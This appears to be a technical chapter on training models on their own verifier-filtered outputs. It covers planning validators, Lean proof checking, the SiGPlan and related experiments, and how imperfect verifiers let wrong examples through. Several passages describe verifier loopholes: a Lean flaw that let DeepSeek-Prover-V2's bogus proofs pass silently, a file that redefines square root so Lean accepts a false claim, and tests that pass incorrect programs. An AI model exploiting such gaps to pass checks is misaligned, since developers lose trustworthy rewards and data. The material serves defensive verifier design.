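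Ammanamanchi and colleagues measured the effect of such errors on benchmark scores. They took 20 statements with certified defects, all unprovable as written, and corrected them by hand. Two proving models had solved none of the originals; one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. Errors that make a statement too easy raise scores instead. On ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate problems, repairing the weakened statements lowered the models' scores.

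Errors from false and vacuous statements can partly cancel in a benchmark score, but not in a training filter. A false statement wastes samples but never enters the accepted set, whereas a vacuous one enters easily. Suppose 5% of the statements are vacuous and the model proves them 90% of the time, but it proves the rest only 10% of the time. With one sample per statement, the vacuous ones supply about a third of the accepted proofs (4.5 of every 14). That share grows as the other problems get harder.

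The other fault, a verifier that doesn't do what its definition requires, also turned up in Lean. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained theorem-proving models on generated proofs that Lean had verified, and later used Lean's verdict as a reward. They found, unexpectedly, that their 7-billion-parameter model had solved 13 problems from the Putnam university competition that their 671-billion-parameter model had not. The small model often used the function Cardinal.toNat, and they presented this as a skill it had discovered through reinforcement learning. They printed two of the proofs as examples.

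Within a day or so of the release, readers were asking why the two proofs seemed to prove nothing. In a forum thread opened by Jiang (2025), *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, one user pointed out that both proofs relied on "apply?", a command that searches Lean's library for a theorem that might help. When the search finds nothing that completes the step, Lean fills the gap with a placeholder called "sorry" and normally prints a warning, but it printed none for these two proofs.

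Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, traced the cause. The function that the small model favoured also triggers an error about universe levels, the indices that Lean attaches to types to avoid paradoxes. In version 4.9.0, which Ren and colleagues used, that error message contained the placeholder, so Lean suppressed it. The error still stopped Lean from processing the theorem, so Lean never reached the step that issues the warning about "sorry". The output showed no error or warning, even though Lean had not recorded any theorem and the kernel had never checked the proof. Zhu reduced the flaw to a two-line "proof" of False, the statement that is never true.

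Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, replied that this was a dropped error message and not an unsound kernel, since nobody could use the missing theorem to prove anything else. That is correct, but the flaw still matters for a filter, which relies on the error message to reject a proof. The original flaw was gone by version 4.13.0. Zhu found a variant that still worked in the newest release, and the developers fixed it in a preliminary version of 4.20.0 in May 2025.

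The flaw had little confirmed effect. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, counted three affected proofs: the two from the Putnam competition and one from miniF2F, a collection of school and olympiad problems. Users in Jiang's thread rechecked the 439 released miniF2F solutions and found that this flaw affected only one. That one was in the validation half, so the published test score of 88.9% did not depend on it. *ProofGate*, a later audit of 635 miniF2F proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and another model, found no placeholders.

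Several standard safeguards would have missed the bad proofs, including two that Rute lists. Compiling the whole project produced no errors, and lean4checker, which runs recorded theorems through the kernel again, had no theorem to run. A command that lists the axioms behind a theorem would have exposed the problem, though only incidentally, because it reports that the theorem doesn't exist. Morrison concluded that any pipeline must confirm that the theorem it reports as proved exists.

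The theorem proved must also be the intended one. To illustrate this, another user in Jiang's thread wrote a file that redefines the square root as a function that returns its input unchanged, and then "proves" that the square root of 2 is 2. Lean accepts it. The tool SafeVerify rejected the file because it compares the statement proved with a reference copy that the author of the proof can't edit. A filter for plans should likewise read the initial state and the goal from its own stored file, never from the model's output.

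### Tests to run before filtering

The cheapest test of a validator is a set of plans whose verdicts are already known. The four-action plan from the previous section, which moves A off B and puts B on C, can supply most of them:

| Change to the plan | Expected verdict |
|---|---|
| Leave out unstack(A, B) | Reject at put-down(A): holding(A) is missing |
| Leave out put-down(A) | Reject at pick-up(B): handempty is missing |
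| Leave out pick-up(B) | Reject at stack(B, C): holding(B) is missing |
| Leave out stack(B, C) | Reject at the end: on(B, C) is missing |
| Add unstack(B, C) at the end | Reject at the end: the goal was true but no longer is |
| Stack B on D, which the file doesn't declare | Reject: no such object |
| Add pick-up(A) and put-down(A) after the second action | Accept |

The reason for each rejection matters as much as the verdict, because a validator that cannot read the file at all will also reject the first six plans. The last row is there to catch that failure. Deleting or swapping actions at random can generate thousands more test plans, but some will still be valid, for example when two unrelated actions change places. Someone therefore has to check any plan the validator unexpectedly accepts before concluding that the validator is wrong. The set should also include the cases that VAL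 and INVAL handled incorrectly: names that run together, actions without preconditions and circular types.

Comparing the validator's verdicts with those of a second one tests it on plans that nobody has labelled. Abdulaziz, Schäffeler and colleagues offer verified validators for classical and temporal PDDL, and one for the format that Fast Downward translates problems into. Running one of these alongside VAL adds little time, since both usually finish within a second. The comparison should use the language model's own samples, including the rejected ones, because plans from a conventional planner barely exercise the error handling. Every disagreement, crash and timeout needs an explanation. The equivalent for Lean is a strict external checker such as comparator, which Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend because it limits the axioms and commands that a proof may use. They note that it doesn't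 address some weaknesses, including the "apply?" flaw, so the pipeline still needs an up-to-date version of Lean.

Validators can agree with each other even when the domain file is wrong. One can test the file by giving a planner an impossible goal, such as placing two blocks directly on top of a third. If the planner finds a valid plan, a precondition is missing. Ammanamanchi and colleagues test Lean statements in a similar way, by searching for numbers that refute a theorem or trying to derive a contradiction from its hypotheses. A powerful solver is useful here because it finds trivial solutions that people overlook. Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, solved Erdős problem 124 in a weaker form than Paul Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistranslation until the system found a trivial proof. A plan that is much shorter than expected may likewise indicate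 an error in the domain file.

A person needs to check the goals, preferably the person who wanted the result. Most people can't judge a goal written as a list of atoms, but they can look at the final state of an accepted plan and say what is wrong with it, such as that the van is still in Leeds. Language models can help decide what a person should check first. Ammanamanchi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 compare English problems with their Lean versions on a test set with many known errors. It caught 91% of the errors, but only about a quarter of the problems it flagged had real errors. It is therefore far too unreliable to approve a specification by itself.

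The last test is to carry out a random sample of the accepted plans in the setting where they are meant to work. The sample should be random because people left to choose will pick plans that look safe. If 60 plans all succeed, the true failure rate is probably below 5%, because a rate of 5% or more would produce 60 straight successes less than one time in twenty. When a plan fails, it is useful to record the first fact about the world that differs from the validator's predicted state. For example, if the gripper drops a box that is too heavy, the incorrect prediction is holding(box), and the next version of the specification can include a weight limit.

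## Running the loop: sampling, filtering, selecting and retraining

Once a validator has passed its tests, the training loop around it is a short program. It is harder to decide how many plans to sample, which valid ones to train on, and what to carry over from one round to the next. SiGPlan, a system built by Gieselmann and colleagues, shows how these decisions fit together. Its results are unusually easy to judge because a conventional planner found the shortest plan for many of the test problems.

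### One round of SiGPlan

SiGPlan uses small transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models. The team trained one from scratch for each of four domains: Blocksworld, Sokoban, Labyrinth and Logistics, in which trucks and aircraft deliver packages in up to 50 cities. For each domain, they generated 100,000 problems and solved them with Fast Downward in its quick setting.

The team had evidence that the waste in these plans, and not the model, was the main obstacle to short solutions. Blocksworld has a specialised solver that finds shortest plans quickly, and a model trained on 999,270 of that solver's plans found the shortest plan for 98.7% of new problems with 11 to 25 blocks. Most domains have no such solver, so SiGPlan has to discover shorter plans itself. It runs 15 rounds, each with the same steps:

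1. Draw 2,000 of the 100,000 problems at random.
2. Sample 200 plans for each problem from the current model.
3. Check every plan against the transition model and the goal, and keep the valid ones.
4. Merge each problem's valid plans into one graph and search it for the shortest route to the goal.
5. If an earlier round or Fast Downward found a plan at least as short, use that one instead.
6. Fine-tune the current model on the resulting pairs of problems and plans.

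One round therefore samples 400,000 plans to obtain at most 2,000 training examples. The 15 rounds together took one day for Blocksworld and three and a half days for Sokoban, with 100 GPUs sampling in parallel.

The record of best plans in step 5 keeps SiGPlan from fine-tuning the model on a longer plan than one already known when a round's samples are poor. The known plan is usually Fast Downward's, because even in the last round only about a quarter of the problems drawn would have come up before (1 − 0.98¹⁴ ≈ 0.25). When all 200 samples for a problem fail, SiGPlan drops the problem from that round, even though it already has a valid plan from Fast Downward. The problems the model does worst on therefore add nothing to the fine-tuning data.

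### Why a spliced plan is valid

In the graph from step 4, each node is a state that some valid plan passed through, and each arrow is an action in a valid plan that leads from one state to the next. The search may leave one sampled plan partway and continue along another, producing a plan the model never sampled. This new plan doesn't need to be validated, because each of its steps comes from a valid plan and starts from the same state as it did there.

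For any path in the graph from the initial state s₀ through states s₁, s₂, … to a state s_k that satisfies the goal, the actions along the path form a valid plan. Each arrow on the path, from sᵢ to sᵢ₊₁ with action aᵢ, came from a plan that passed the check, so pre(aᵢ) ⊆ sᵢ and sᵢ₊₁ = F(sᵢ, aᵢ). By assumption, g ⊆ s_k. These are all the conditions in the definition of a valid plan. The actions can come from different samples because neither condition on an arrow depends on how the plan reached sᵢ.

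The spliced plan can be shorter than every valid sample, and it is never longer than the shortest one, because that sample is itself a path in the graph. If two ten-action plans reach the same state, one after four actions and the other after six, then following the first plan to that state and the second from there takes eight actions.

The argument holds only if the state contains everything that later actions depend on. If a delivery domain records fuel, a truck in Leeds with a full tank and one with an empty tank are different states, and the search can't jump between them. But the state may not capture rules about the order of actions. Huang and colleagues required the yellow block to move immediately after every move of the red one. Two plans that each obey this rule can break it when spliced, if the path leaves the first plan just after the red block moves and joins the second where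 another block moves next.

The wasteful candidate in the earlier three-block example shows what the search does with a single plan. Block A starts on B, and the goal is B on C. The plan and the states it passes through are:

| Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | 0: A on B |
| unstack(A, B) | 1: A in the hand |
| put-down(A) | 2: all three blocks on the table |
| pick-up(A) | 1 again |
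| put-down(A) | 2 again |
| pick-up(B) | 3: B in the hand |
| stack(B, C) | 4: B on C |

The plan has six actions but visits only five different states. Breadth-first search explores the graph from the start, checking every state one action away, then every state two actions away, and so on. It reaches state 2 after two actions, then continues to state 3 and the goal without returning to state 1. This gives the shortest plan (unstack, put-down, pick-up, stack), even if the model never sampled it.

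Most of the reduction in plan length seems to come from picking the shortest of many samples. With 1,000 samples per Blocksworld problem, the search shortened the starting model's plans from 59.9 actions to 57.2 on average. After training, it shortened them only from 40.91 to 40.86, because the model's plans already had few unnecessary actions.

A filter without such a search keeps any wasted steps in the outputs it accepts. In *Training the Orchestrator*, Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026) recorded sessions in which a language model repaired faulty PDDL files by choosing, step by step, which of 21 repair routines to run. They kept the sessions that ended in a valid plan and trained a small model to make the same choices. They describe each choice as demonstrably correct, which is too strong, because a session can try three useless repairs before the right one and still end in a valid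 plan. They also use a language model as a further filter, which may remove some of the useless repairs.

### What 15 rounds changed

The team tested the models on 1,000 new problems per domain. These are the results with ten samples per problem, using the shortest valid one:

| Domain | Average plan length, before → after | Shortest possible plans found, before → after | Seconds per problem, after |
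|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 69.0 → 41.9 | 76 → 495 of 625 | 0.5 |
| Logistics | 161.9 → 146.1 | 62 → 95 of 169 | 2.2 |
| Labyrinth | 25.0 → 15.5 | 284 → 619 of 955 | 0.5 |
| Sokoban | 134.3 → 118.8 | 195 → 406 of 468 | 4.1 |

Plans became 39% shorter in Blocksworld, 38% shorter in Labyrinth, 12% shorter in Sokoban and 10% shorter in Logistics, and all four differences were statistically significant. The counts of shortest plans cover only the problems that Fast Downward could solve optimally within 48 hours, which are presumably the easier ones. In Logistics, that leaves 169 of the 1,000 problems.

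Fast Downward also has a setting that keeps improving its plan until time runs out. With 20 minutes per problem, its plans averaged 44.9 actions in Blocksworld and 143.4 in Sokoban, longer than those the trained model produced in seconds. But on the problems with a known optimum, it found a shortest plan more often than the model with ten samples in all four domains, including on 595 of 625 problems in Blocksworld. The model therefore seems to have an advantage in speed and on larger problems. With 1,000 samples, the model did better than Fast Downward in every domain except Logistics, but it took 21 seconds per problem in Blocksworld and nearly seven minutes in Sokoban.

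Average plan lengths can mislead when two methods solve different problems. In Sokoban, the trained model's plans averaged 118.8 actions with ten samples and 122.0 with a thousand. With a thousand samples, the model solved 42 more problems, probably hard ones with long solutions, which would raise the average. On the problems solved in both settings, plans were slightly shorter with a thousand samples.

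### Valid training plans, invalid new ones

As the Sokoban and Labyrinth failures mentioned earlier show, training only on valid plans doesn't make every new plan valid. This table gives the percentage of problems for which at least one sample was valid:

| Domain | 10 samples, before → after | 1,000 samples, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 99.8 → 99.4 | 99.9 → 99.9 |
| Logistics | 99.3 → 99.3 | 99.9 → 99.7 |
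| Labyrinth | 96.7 → 98.7 | 100.0 → 99.3 |
| Sokoban | 94.6 → 94.4 | 99.2 → 98.6 |

Gieselmann and colleagues report a significant difference in only one of the eight before-and-after comparisons, Labyrinth with ten samples (p = 0.022). The Blocksworld difference is four problems in a thousand, which is too small to show that training made the model less reliable.

The Labyrinth result with 1,000 samples is less clear. The starting model solved every problem, so the trained model's seven failures were all on problems solved before training. Seven losses and no gains would arise by chance about 1.6% of the time, but correcting for the team's six comparisons per domain raises that to about 9%, which is weak evidence of a real decline. A test on more problems would be worthwhile, because a decline that appears only with many samples would fit a model whose plans had become less varied.

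Taking more samples had a clearer effect than training did. In Sokoban, going from ten samples to a thousand significantly raised the number of problems solved, before and after the 15 rounds of training. A developer who needs valid plans therefore still has to run the validator when the model is in use.

### The same loop with and without the filter

SiGPlan's results don't show how much of the improvement came from filtering. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues tested this with Qwen3 4B, a general-purpose language model with four billion parameters, in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025). They wanted to imitate the process in which people publish a chatbot's successful answers and the next model trains on them.

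They gave the model 1,000 tasks in each of three domains: Blocksworld, Sokoban and Rovers, in which robots on Mars collect samples and send back data. For each task, the model wrote out some reasoning and one plan. If VAL accepted the plan, the filter kept the whole trace. Corrêa and colleagues then pooled the valid traces from all generations so far, kept one per task, and fine-tuned the original model on them to make the next generation. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 1,000, averaged over three runs:

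| Condition | Original | Generation 1 | Generation 3 | Generation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, filtered | 52.0 | 109.6 | 148.6 | 154.0 |
| Blocksworld, unfiltered | 52.0 | 71.0 | 84.3 | 79.3 |
| Rovers, filtered | 41.0 | 131.0 | 206.6 | 205.6 |
| Sokoban, filtered | 32.6 | 58.0 | 80.0 | 96.6 |

In Blocksworld, the filtered loop ended with nearly twice the score of the unfiltered one, although its fifth generation trained on only 356 traces and the unfiltered loop's trained on 4,017. Some of this gap may come from the filtered loop's rule of keeping at most one trace per task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filter. With 4,017 traces for 1,000 tasks, the unfiltered set must have included several for some tasks, and Corrêa and colleagues mention that keeping several valid traces per task made results worse.

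Even the unfiltered loop beat the original model, and Corrêa and colleagues attribute this to better PDDL syntax and more reliable instruction-following. Zhang's unfiltered model also improved in its first round. An early gain is therefore poor evidence that a filter is working, unless someone also runs the loop without the filter.

The experiment's main weakness is that it scored each generation on the same tasks that supplied the training traces. A later generation might solve a task because it had trained on a valid plan for that task. The scores therefore can't show how well the model would do on new tasks. The longer plans that later generations found can't show this either, because they solve tasks from the same set. SiGPlan avoids the problem by testing on separate tasks.

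The model was far from simply memorising its training data. Its dataset of 356 traces, a tenth of them set aside for validation, held valid plans for 356 different tasks. The fifth generation solved only 154 tasks per run, so it must have failed on about 200 of those. Part of the gain was greater consistency. The original model solved only 5 Blocksworld tasks in all three runs, while the fifth generation solved 38.

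Corrêa and colleagues also prove a version of the link between filtering and reinforcement learning that *STaR* pointed out.

### Training on 24 plans

A much smaller accepted set can be enough when the model already has the skill but uses it unreliably. In *Governance Records as Supervision*, Salas (2026) studied the repair of structured workflows, in which a model must replace a plan that no longer works. The main experiment used Blocksworld problems with five or six blocks, in which the state changes partway through a plan.

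The model, Qwen3-14B, can reason at length before answering or answer directly. Salas let it reason, allowed up to eight attempts at each of 32 problems, and kept the first plan that VAL accepted. This produced plans for 24 problems. Salas then fine-tuned the same model to give those plans directly, without the reasoning. The fine-tuning took about a minute.

On 80 new problems with one attempt each, the original model solved 1 when it answered directly and 30 when it reasoned first. The fine-tuned model solved 57 directly, using about 1/86 as many tokens as the reasoning took. Better formatting explains little of this, because 71 of the original model's 80 direct answers were already well formed. Salas repeated the training with eight other random seeds, and the resulting models solved between 45 and 70 problems. The improvement therefore holds across seeds for this set of plans and this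 type of problem, but nobody has shown that it extends to other domains.

Salas also tested whether the validator's choice of plans mattered. The 24 problems had 52 well-formed candidate plans in total. The first training set contained the plans that VAL accepted. The second contained the plan that the model judged best for each problem, and 20 of these 24 plans were valid. The third contained one well-formed plan for each problem, chosen without regard to validity, and 15 were valid. In the original run, models trained on these sets solved 102, 69 and 55 of 160 new problems respectively, which looks like strong evidence that selecting plans with the validator helps.

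The earlier result did not hold up over eight more seeds. VAL's choices did better on some seeds and the model's own choices did better on others, clearly so on one (p = 0.37 overall). VAL's advantage over ignoring validity was more consistent but also not significant (p = 0.07). Averaged over all seeds, the model solved 39.0% of problems after training on VAL's choices, 35.8% after training on its own choices and 27.3% after training on the set that ignored validity.

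This is limited evidence against filtering because all three sets used only problems for which VAL had accepted a plan. Thirteen of the 24 problems had just one candidate, so those 13 valid plans were in every set and the comparison could test filtering only on the other 11 problems. The results do show that a single training run is too noisy to compare ways of selecting a few dozen examples.

In one of Salas's early evaluations, VAL couldn't load a file it needed, and the script counted each failed launch as a rejected plan. Any filter could fail this way. Salas discarded the results, changed the script to stop on unexpected errors, and scored the saved outputs again.

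### Choices and the evidence for them

The three experiments made different choices at almost every step:

| | Gieselmann and colleagues | Corrêa and colleagues | Salas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples per problem in a round | 200 | 1 | Up to 8 |
| Output kept | Shortest plan from search or record | Shortest plan, then shortest reasoning | First valid plan |
| Model that is fine-tuned | Previous round's | Original | Original |

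**Number of samples.** If a problem's solve rate is p, the chance that n samples include at least one correct output is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a solve rate of 1%, eight samples give an 8% chance and 200 give 87%. At 0.1%, 200 samples give 18%. Solve rates also tend to be very high or very low. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) reports that one mathematical model almost always solved about 40% of the problems in a large collection and almost never solved another 18%. If any correct output will do, extra samples are mostly wasted on both groups.

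Stopping at the first accepted output saves attempts on easy problems but not on those the model never solves. Salas's 32 problems took 118 attempts, of which 64 went to the eight problems that never yielded a plan. SiGPlan keeps sampling after a success to find the shortest plan it can, but doesn't report whether 50 samples would have worked as well as 200.

At the other extreme, *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026) describes training on a single unverified sample per problem, drawn with carefully chosen sampling settings. This is another reason to compare any filtered run with an unfiltered one.

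**Temperature** controls how often sampling departs from the model's most likely choice. The program divides the model's score for each option by the temperature before converting scores to probabilities. An option 100 times as likely as another at temperature 1 is only 10 times as likely at temperature 2. Higher temperatures give more varied plans, but more of them are invalid. Gieselmann and colleagues used 1 for Logistics and Labyrinth and 2 for Blocksworld and Sokoban, where they found that 2 gave a better balance. Corrêa and colleagues used 0.6.

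A validator that takes little compute makes it practical to sample at high temperatures, because it can check many samples per problem. Suppose a higher temperature raises the chance of a mistake from 1% to 10% per action. The share of valid 40-action plans then falls from 67% to 1.5%, but 200 samples will still contain about three valid ones. With one sample per problem, only about 1.5% of problems would yield a valid plan to train on.

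Keeping every accepted output over-represents easy problems in the training set. With 200 samples per problem, a problem solved 90% of the time supplies about 180 accepted outputs, while one solved 1% of the time supplies about two. Keeping one accepted output per problem removes this imbalance. Corrêa and colleagues found that this worked better than keeping them all, though they give no figures.

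More data also stops helping at some point. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), which used a language model as the verifier, doubling the training set from 20,000 to 40,000 examples slightly lowered scores on two tests. Early results can also depend on luck, as in Salas's study. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), Yue and Qu fine-tuned a model on its own correct solutions to geometry problems and found that large initial gains varied with the random seed. Training for diversity gave a steadier improvement.

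When several plans pass the validator, there is a strong case for keeping the shortest rather than a random one, because shorter plans are usually better and the validator has checked every action that remains. Choosing the shortest reasoning text is riskier, since the filter typically checks only the final answer. *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) trained models on their shortest correct samples so that they would reason briefly without extra sampling later.

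Lorup (2026), in *Concise-9B*, measured the downside of this more precisely. In each of two rounds, a nine-billion-parameter model wrote four solutions to each of about 3,000 problems and trained mainly on the two shortest correct ones. After training, the model used 34% fewer tokens on 8,983 new problems, and its accuracy was 82.0%, compared with 82.2% before. But when Lorup let both versions reason for up to 80,000 tokens, the trained version solved 25 fewer of 1,276 hard problems, mostly in competition mathematics.

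The cap on sample length may also have contributed. Lorup limited training samples to about 8,000 tokens, while the original model averaged 16,000 on a set of development problems, so solutions that needed long reasoning could rarely enter the training set. A run that picked correct samples at random under the same cap would separate the cap's effect from that of the selection rule.

**Keeping earlier rounds.** SiGPlan fine-tunes the previous round's model on the current round's problems only. *EVO-WAM* (2026), which trains a model that generates video and actions, also continues from the previous model, but mixes in the verified data from all earlier rounds and the original training data. Its stated aims are to preserve variety and limit how far the training data shifts between updates. Corrêa and colleagues also keep the data from all earlier rounds, but restart from the original model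 each time. None of the three reports a direct comparison of these options.

Restarting training lets a developer undo a bad round's effect on the model by removing that round's data. Keeping old data also keeps its false positives, so a developer who fixes a bug in the validator should recheck everything accepted so far.

**When to stop.** Gains usually shrink after a few rounds. By round five, SiGPlan had achieved nearly 90% of its total reduction in plan length in Blocksworld, but only half in Logistics. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), the share of problems that a model could solve within eight samples rose in each of two rounds, but on the easier problems the second increase was smaller.

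Working with a set of invented scheduling problems, Salas decided in advance to stop the loop if a round raised the number solved by fewer than four. The third round raised it from 33 to 35 out of 48, so Salas stopped there.

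## Estimating how many wrong examples an imperfect verifier lets through

A correct plan validator never accepts a plan that breaks the rules in the PDDL files, and formal-proof checkers are nearly as strict. Most tasks have no verifier this strict. If the verifier is an answer checker, a test suite or another language model, the accepted set will contain some wrong outputs, and a developer needs to estimate how many before training on it. The false positive rate alone isn't enough for this estimate, because it is calculated as a share of all wrong outputs rather than of accepted outputs.

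### From error rates to the share of wrong examples

Let p be the solve rate on a problem, f the verifier's false positive rate and m its false negative rate. A fraction 1 − p of the model's outputs is wrong, and the verifier accepts f of those, which makes (1 − p)f. A fraction p is correct, and the verifier accepts 1 − m of those, which makes p(1 − m). The accepted set contains both, so by Bayes' rule

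share wrong = (1 − p)f / ((1 − p)f + p(1 − m)).

With f = 2% and m = 10%, 10,000 outputs divide up like this:

| Solve rate | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs accepted | Share of accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 of 5,000 | 4,500 of 5,000 | 2% |
| 5% | 190 of 9,500 | 450 of 500 | 30% |
| 0.5% | 199 of 9,950 | 45 of 50 | 82% |

The verifier has the same error rates in all three rows, but the ratio of wrong to correct outputs it checks differs. That ratio is (1 − p)/p before filtering and (1 − p)/p × f/(1 − m) afterwards, so with these error rates the filter always divides it by 45. At a solve rate of 50%, the ratio starts at 1 to 1, and filtering leaves one wrong output for every 45 correct ones. At 0.5%, it starts at 199 to 1 and is still above 4 to 1 after filtering.

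Filtering makes the data cleaner whenever f is less than 1 − m. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) include the same condition in their model of verifier errors in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. But a filter can greatly improve the data and still leave mostly wrong examples. Here, half of the accepted outputs are wrong once the solve rate falls to about 2%.

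A verifier can therefore look accurate in testing and then fill the hard part of a dataset with errors. Someone who inspects 460 accepted answers to easy problems will find about ten mistakes and may conclude that 98% of the answers the filter accepts are correct. For that to hold on problems with a solve rate of 0.5%, the verifier could accept no more than about one in 11,000 wrong outputs.

False negatives affect the share of wrong examples much less than false positives do. At a solve rate of 5%, raising the false-negative rate m from 10% to 50% increases the wrong share from 30% to 43%. Halving the false-positive rate f to 1%, with m still at 10%, reduces the wrong share from 30% to 17%.

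### Sampling until something passes

Extra attempts at a single problem don't change these percentages, because the attempts are independent. An output that passes on the 200th attempt is no more likely to be wrong than one that passes on the first. Across a set of problems, though, extra attempts raise the share of wrong examples. Easy problems yield an accepted output within a few attempts, so further sampling mainly adds examples from hard problems, where a larger share of accepted outputs is wrong.

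Suppose a dataset has 500 easy problems with a solve rate of 50% and 500 hard ones with a solve rate of 0.5%. The verifier has the same error rates as before, and the training program keeps one accepted output per problem, chosen at random. On average, the result is:

| Attempts per problem | Examples from easy problems | Examples from hard problems | Share of all examples that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
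| 1 | 230 | 12 | 6% |
| 8 | 496 | 90 | 14% |
| 200 | 500 | 496 | 42% |

Sampling many times and keeping one output per problem can raise the share of wrong examples when the verifier is imperfect, although there are good reasons to do both. Keeping every accepted output from the 200 attempts would hold that share at 6%, but only because the easy problems would then supply about 95% of the data.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this effect in computer code. They had models write at least 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and used the original tests as the verifier. They then ran the passing programs on HumanEval+, which has many more tests for the same tasks. For Llama 3.1 70B, wrong programs became far more common as the number of attempts grew, because the model solved the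 easy tasks quickly and kept trying on the hard ones. The increase was more gradual for the Code Llama models, and they found no obvious reason for the difference. When they set the penalty for a wrong program at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined. They expect training sets built this way to have the same problem, but did not train a model to check.

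Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the limit exactly. Let a = p(1 − m) be the chance that an output is both correct and accepted, and s = a + (1 − p)f the chance that it is accepted at all. If a program draws N outputs and picks one at random from those that pass, the chance of ending up with a correct one is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

As N grows, the bracketed term approaches 1 and the whole expression approaches a/s, which is one minus the wrong share from Bayes' rule. For the hard problems above, the limit is 18%, however many samples the program draws.

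### Working from the acceptance rate

The formula needs the solve rate, which a developer can't observe without knowing which outputs are correct. The acceptance rate s is easy to observe, and it gives an upper limit on the fraction of accepted outputs that are wrong. Wrong accepted outputs make up at most a fraction f of all outputs, so they make up at most f/s of the accepted ones. If f is 2% and the verifier accepts 40% of the outputs for a problem, at most 5% of the accepted outputs are wrong. If it accepts 2.5%, the limit is 80%.

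A developer can also rearrange the expression for s to estimate the solve rate: p = (s − f)/(1 − m − f). This estimate is unreliable when the acceptance rate is close to f, which is where it matters most, because few people know a verifier's false positive rate precisely enough. For example, an acceptance rate of 2.44% implies a solve rate of 0.5% if f is 2%, but only 0.05% if f is 2.4%.

The simplest safeguard is a minimum acceptance rate. A developer can keep the wrong share below 10% when f is 2% by dropping every problem on which the verifier accepts fewer than 20% of outputs. This removes the hard problems, which may be the reason for running the loop, and it depends on an accurate value of f for the problems that remain.

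### Error rates of real verifiers

**Answer checkers.** A rule-based answer checker extracts the final answer from a solution, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the key. Its typical mistake is to reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form, such as an inequality where the key has an interval. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular checkers on solutions to problems from four mathematics training sets, using GPT-4o's judgements, which agreed closely with people's, as the standard. On solutions from a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, over 99% of what each checker accepted was correct, but the checkers rejected 14% of the correct solutions on average, and up to 22% on a more difficult set.

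The 99% figure describes the accepted set, so it doesn't mean that f is below 1%. For example, if the model had solved 80% of the problems, an f of 3.4% would fit that figure. At a solve rate of 5%, the same f would make 43% of the accepted solutions wrong. The true f is probably much lower, since a wrong answer rarely matches the key by accident.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 responses that another rule-based checker had rejected and found that 38.5% of them were correct. The most common causes of these wrongful rejections were differences in language, formatting and notation. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected responses, so it is not m either. The abstract wrongly presents it as a share of all the model's responses. The model had written four responses to each of about 250,000 problems. If nearly all of the other 774,000 responses were correct and passed,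 m would be about 10%. It would be higher if many of them were wrong or lacked an answer in the required format.

A unit test suite runs a program on a fixed set of inputs, so it misses any error those inputs don't trigger. One HumanEval task is to return the positive numbers in a list. Stroebl and his co-authors found a program that passed despite wrongly converting decimals to whole numbers, because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Other programs failed on an empty list or took too long on large inputs. Tests can also be too strict. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of tests that a language model wrote to repair weak suites, in which 61.9% were defective and rejected even the reference solution.

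A language model judge reads a solution and decides whether it is right, often without an answer key. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* describes such verifiers as noisy, often poorly calibrated and prone to high false positive rates.

The table gives the rates for several verifiers, along with the wrong share they would produce at a solve rate of 5%:

| Verifier | Outputs tested | f | m | Wrong share at p = 5% |
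|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker (Gupta and Joshi) | MATH-500, a set of competition problems | 0% | 10.4% | 0% |
| Original tests (Iyengar) | HumanEval programs by Vicuna-7B | 1.5% | 0% | 22% |
| Original tests (Iyengar) | HumanEval programs by GPT-4o | 31% | 0% | 85% |
| Original tests (Gupta and Joshi) | Programs for MBPP, a set of simple tasks | 15.3% | 0% | 74% |
| Language model as judge (Gupta and Joshi) | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 88% |
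| Eight language models as judges (Iyengar) | MATH-500 answers by Llama 3.1 70B | 51% | 7% | 91% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a scoring model (Gupta and Joshi) | Correct answers and artificially corrupted ones | 2.0% | 39.2% | 38% |

The rows from Gupta and Joshi's survey contain other teams' measurements. The original tests have no false negatives because a program counts as correct only if it passes the extended suite, which includes them. However, when researchers examined the MBPP programs that only the extended tests rejected, about half turned out not to be wrong, so the true f is well below 15.3%.

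A judging model can also be too strict. AceMath-7B-RM has a low false positive rate but rejects nearly two in five correct answers. Its false positive rate may be low partly because the test used artificially corrupted answers, which could be easier to spot than mistakes a model makes by itself.

The survey also reports that, for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, a deliberate search found an incorrect repair that passed the tests. This figure is the share of tasks whose tests have a gap someone could find. It differs from f, which is how often a model's ordinary mistakes pass the tests and is probably smaller.

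### Why one average rate misleads

The last column of the table assumes that f and m stay the same on harder problems. Cai and colleagues similarly assume in their theory that neither rate depends on the problem or the output. They acknowledge that real errors depend on content, and treat their two rates as averages.

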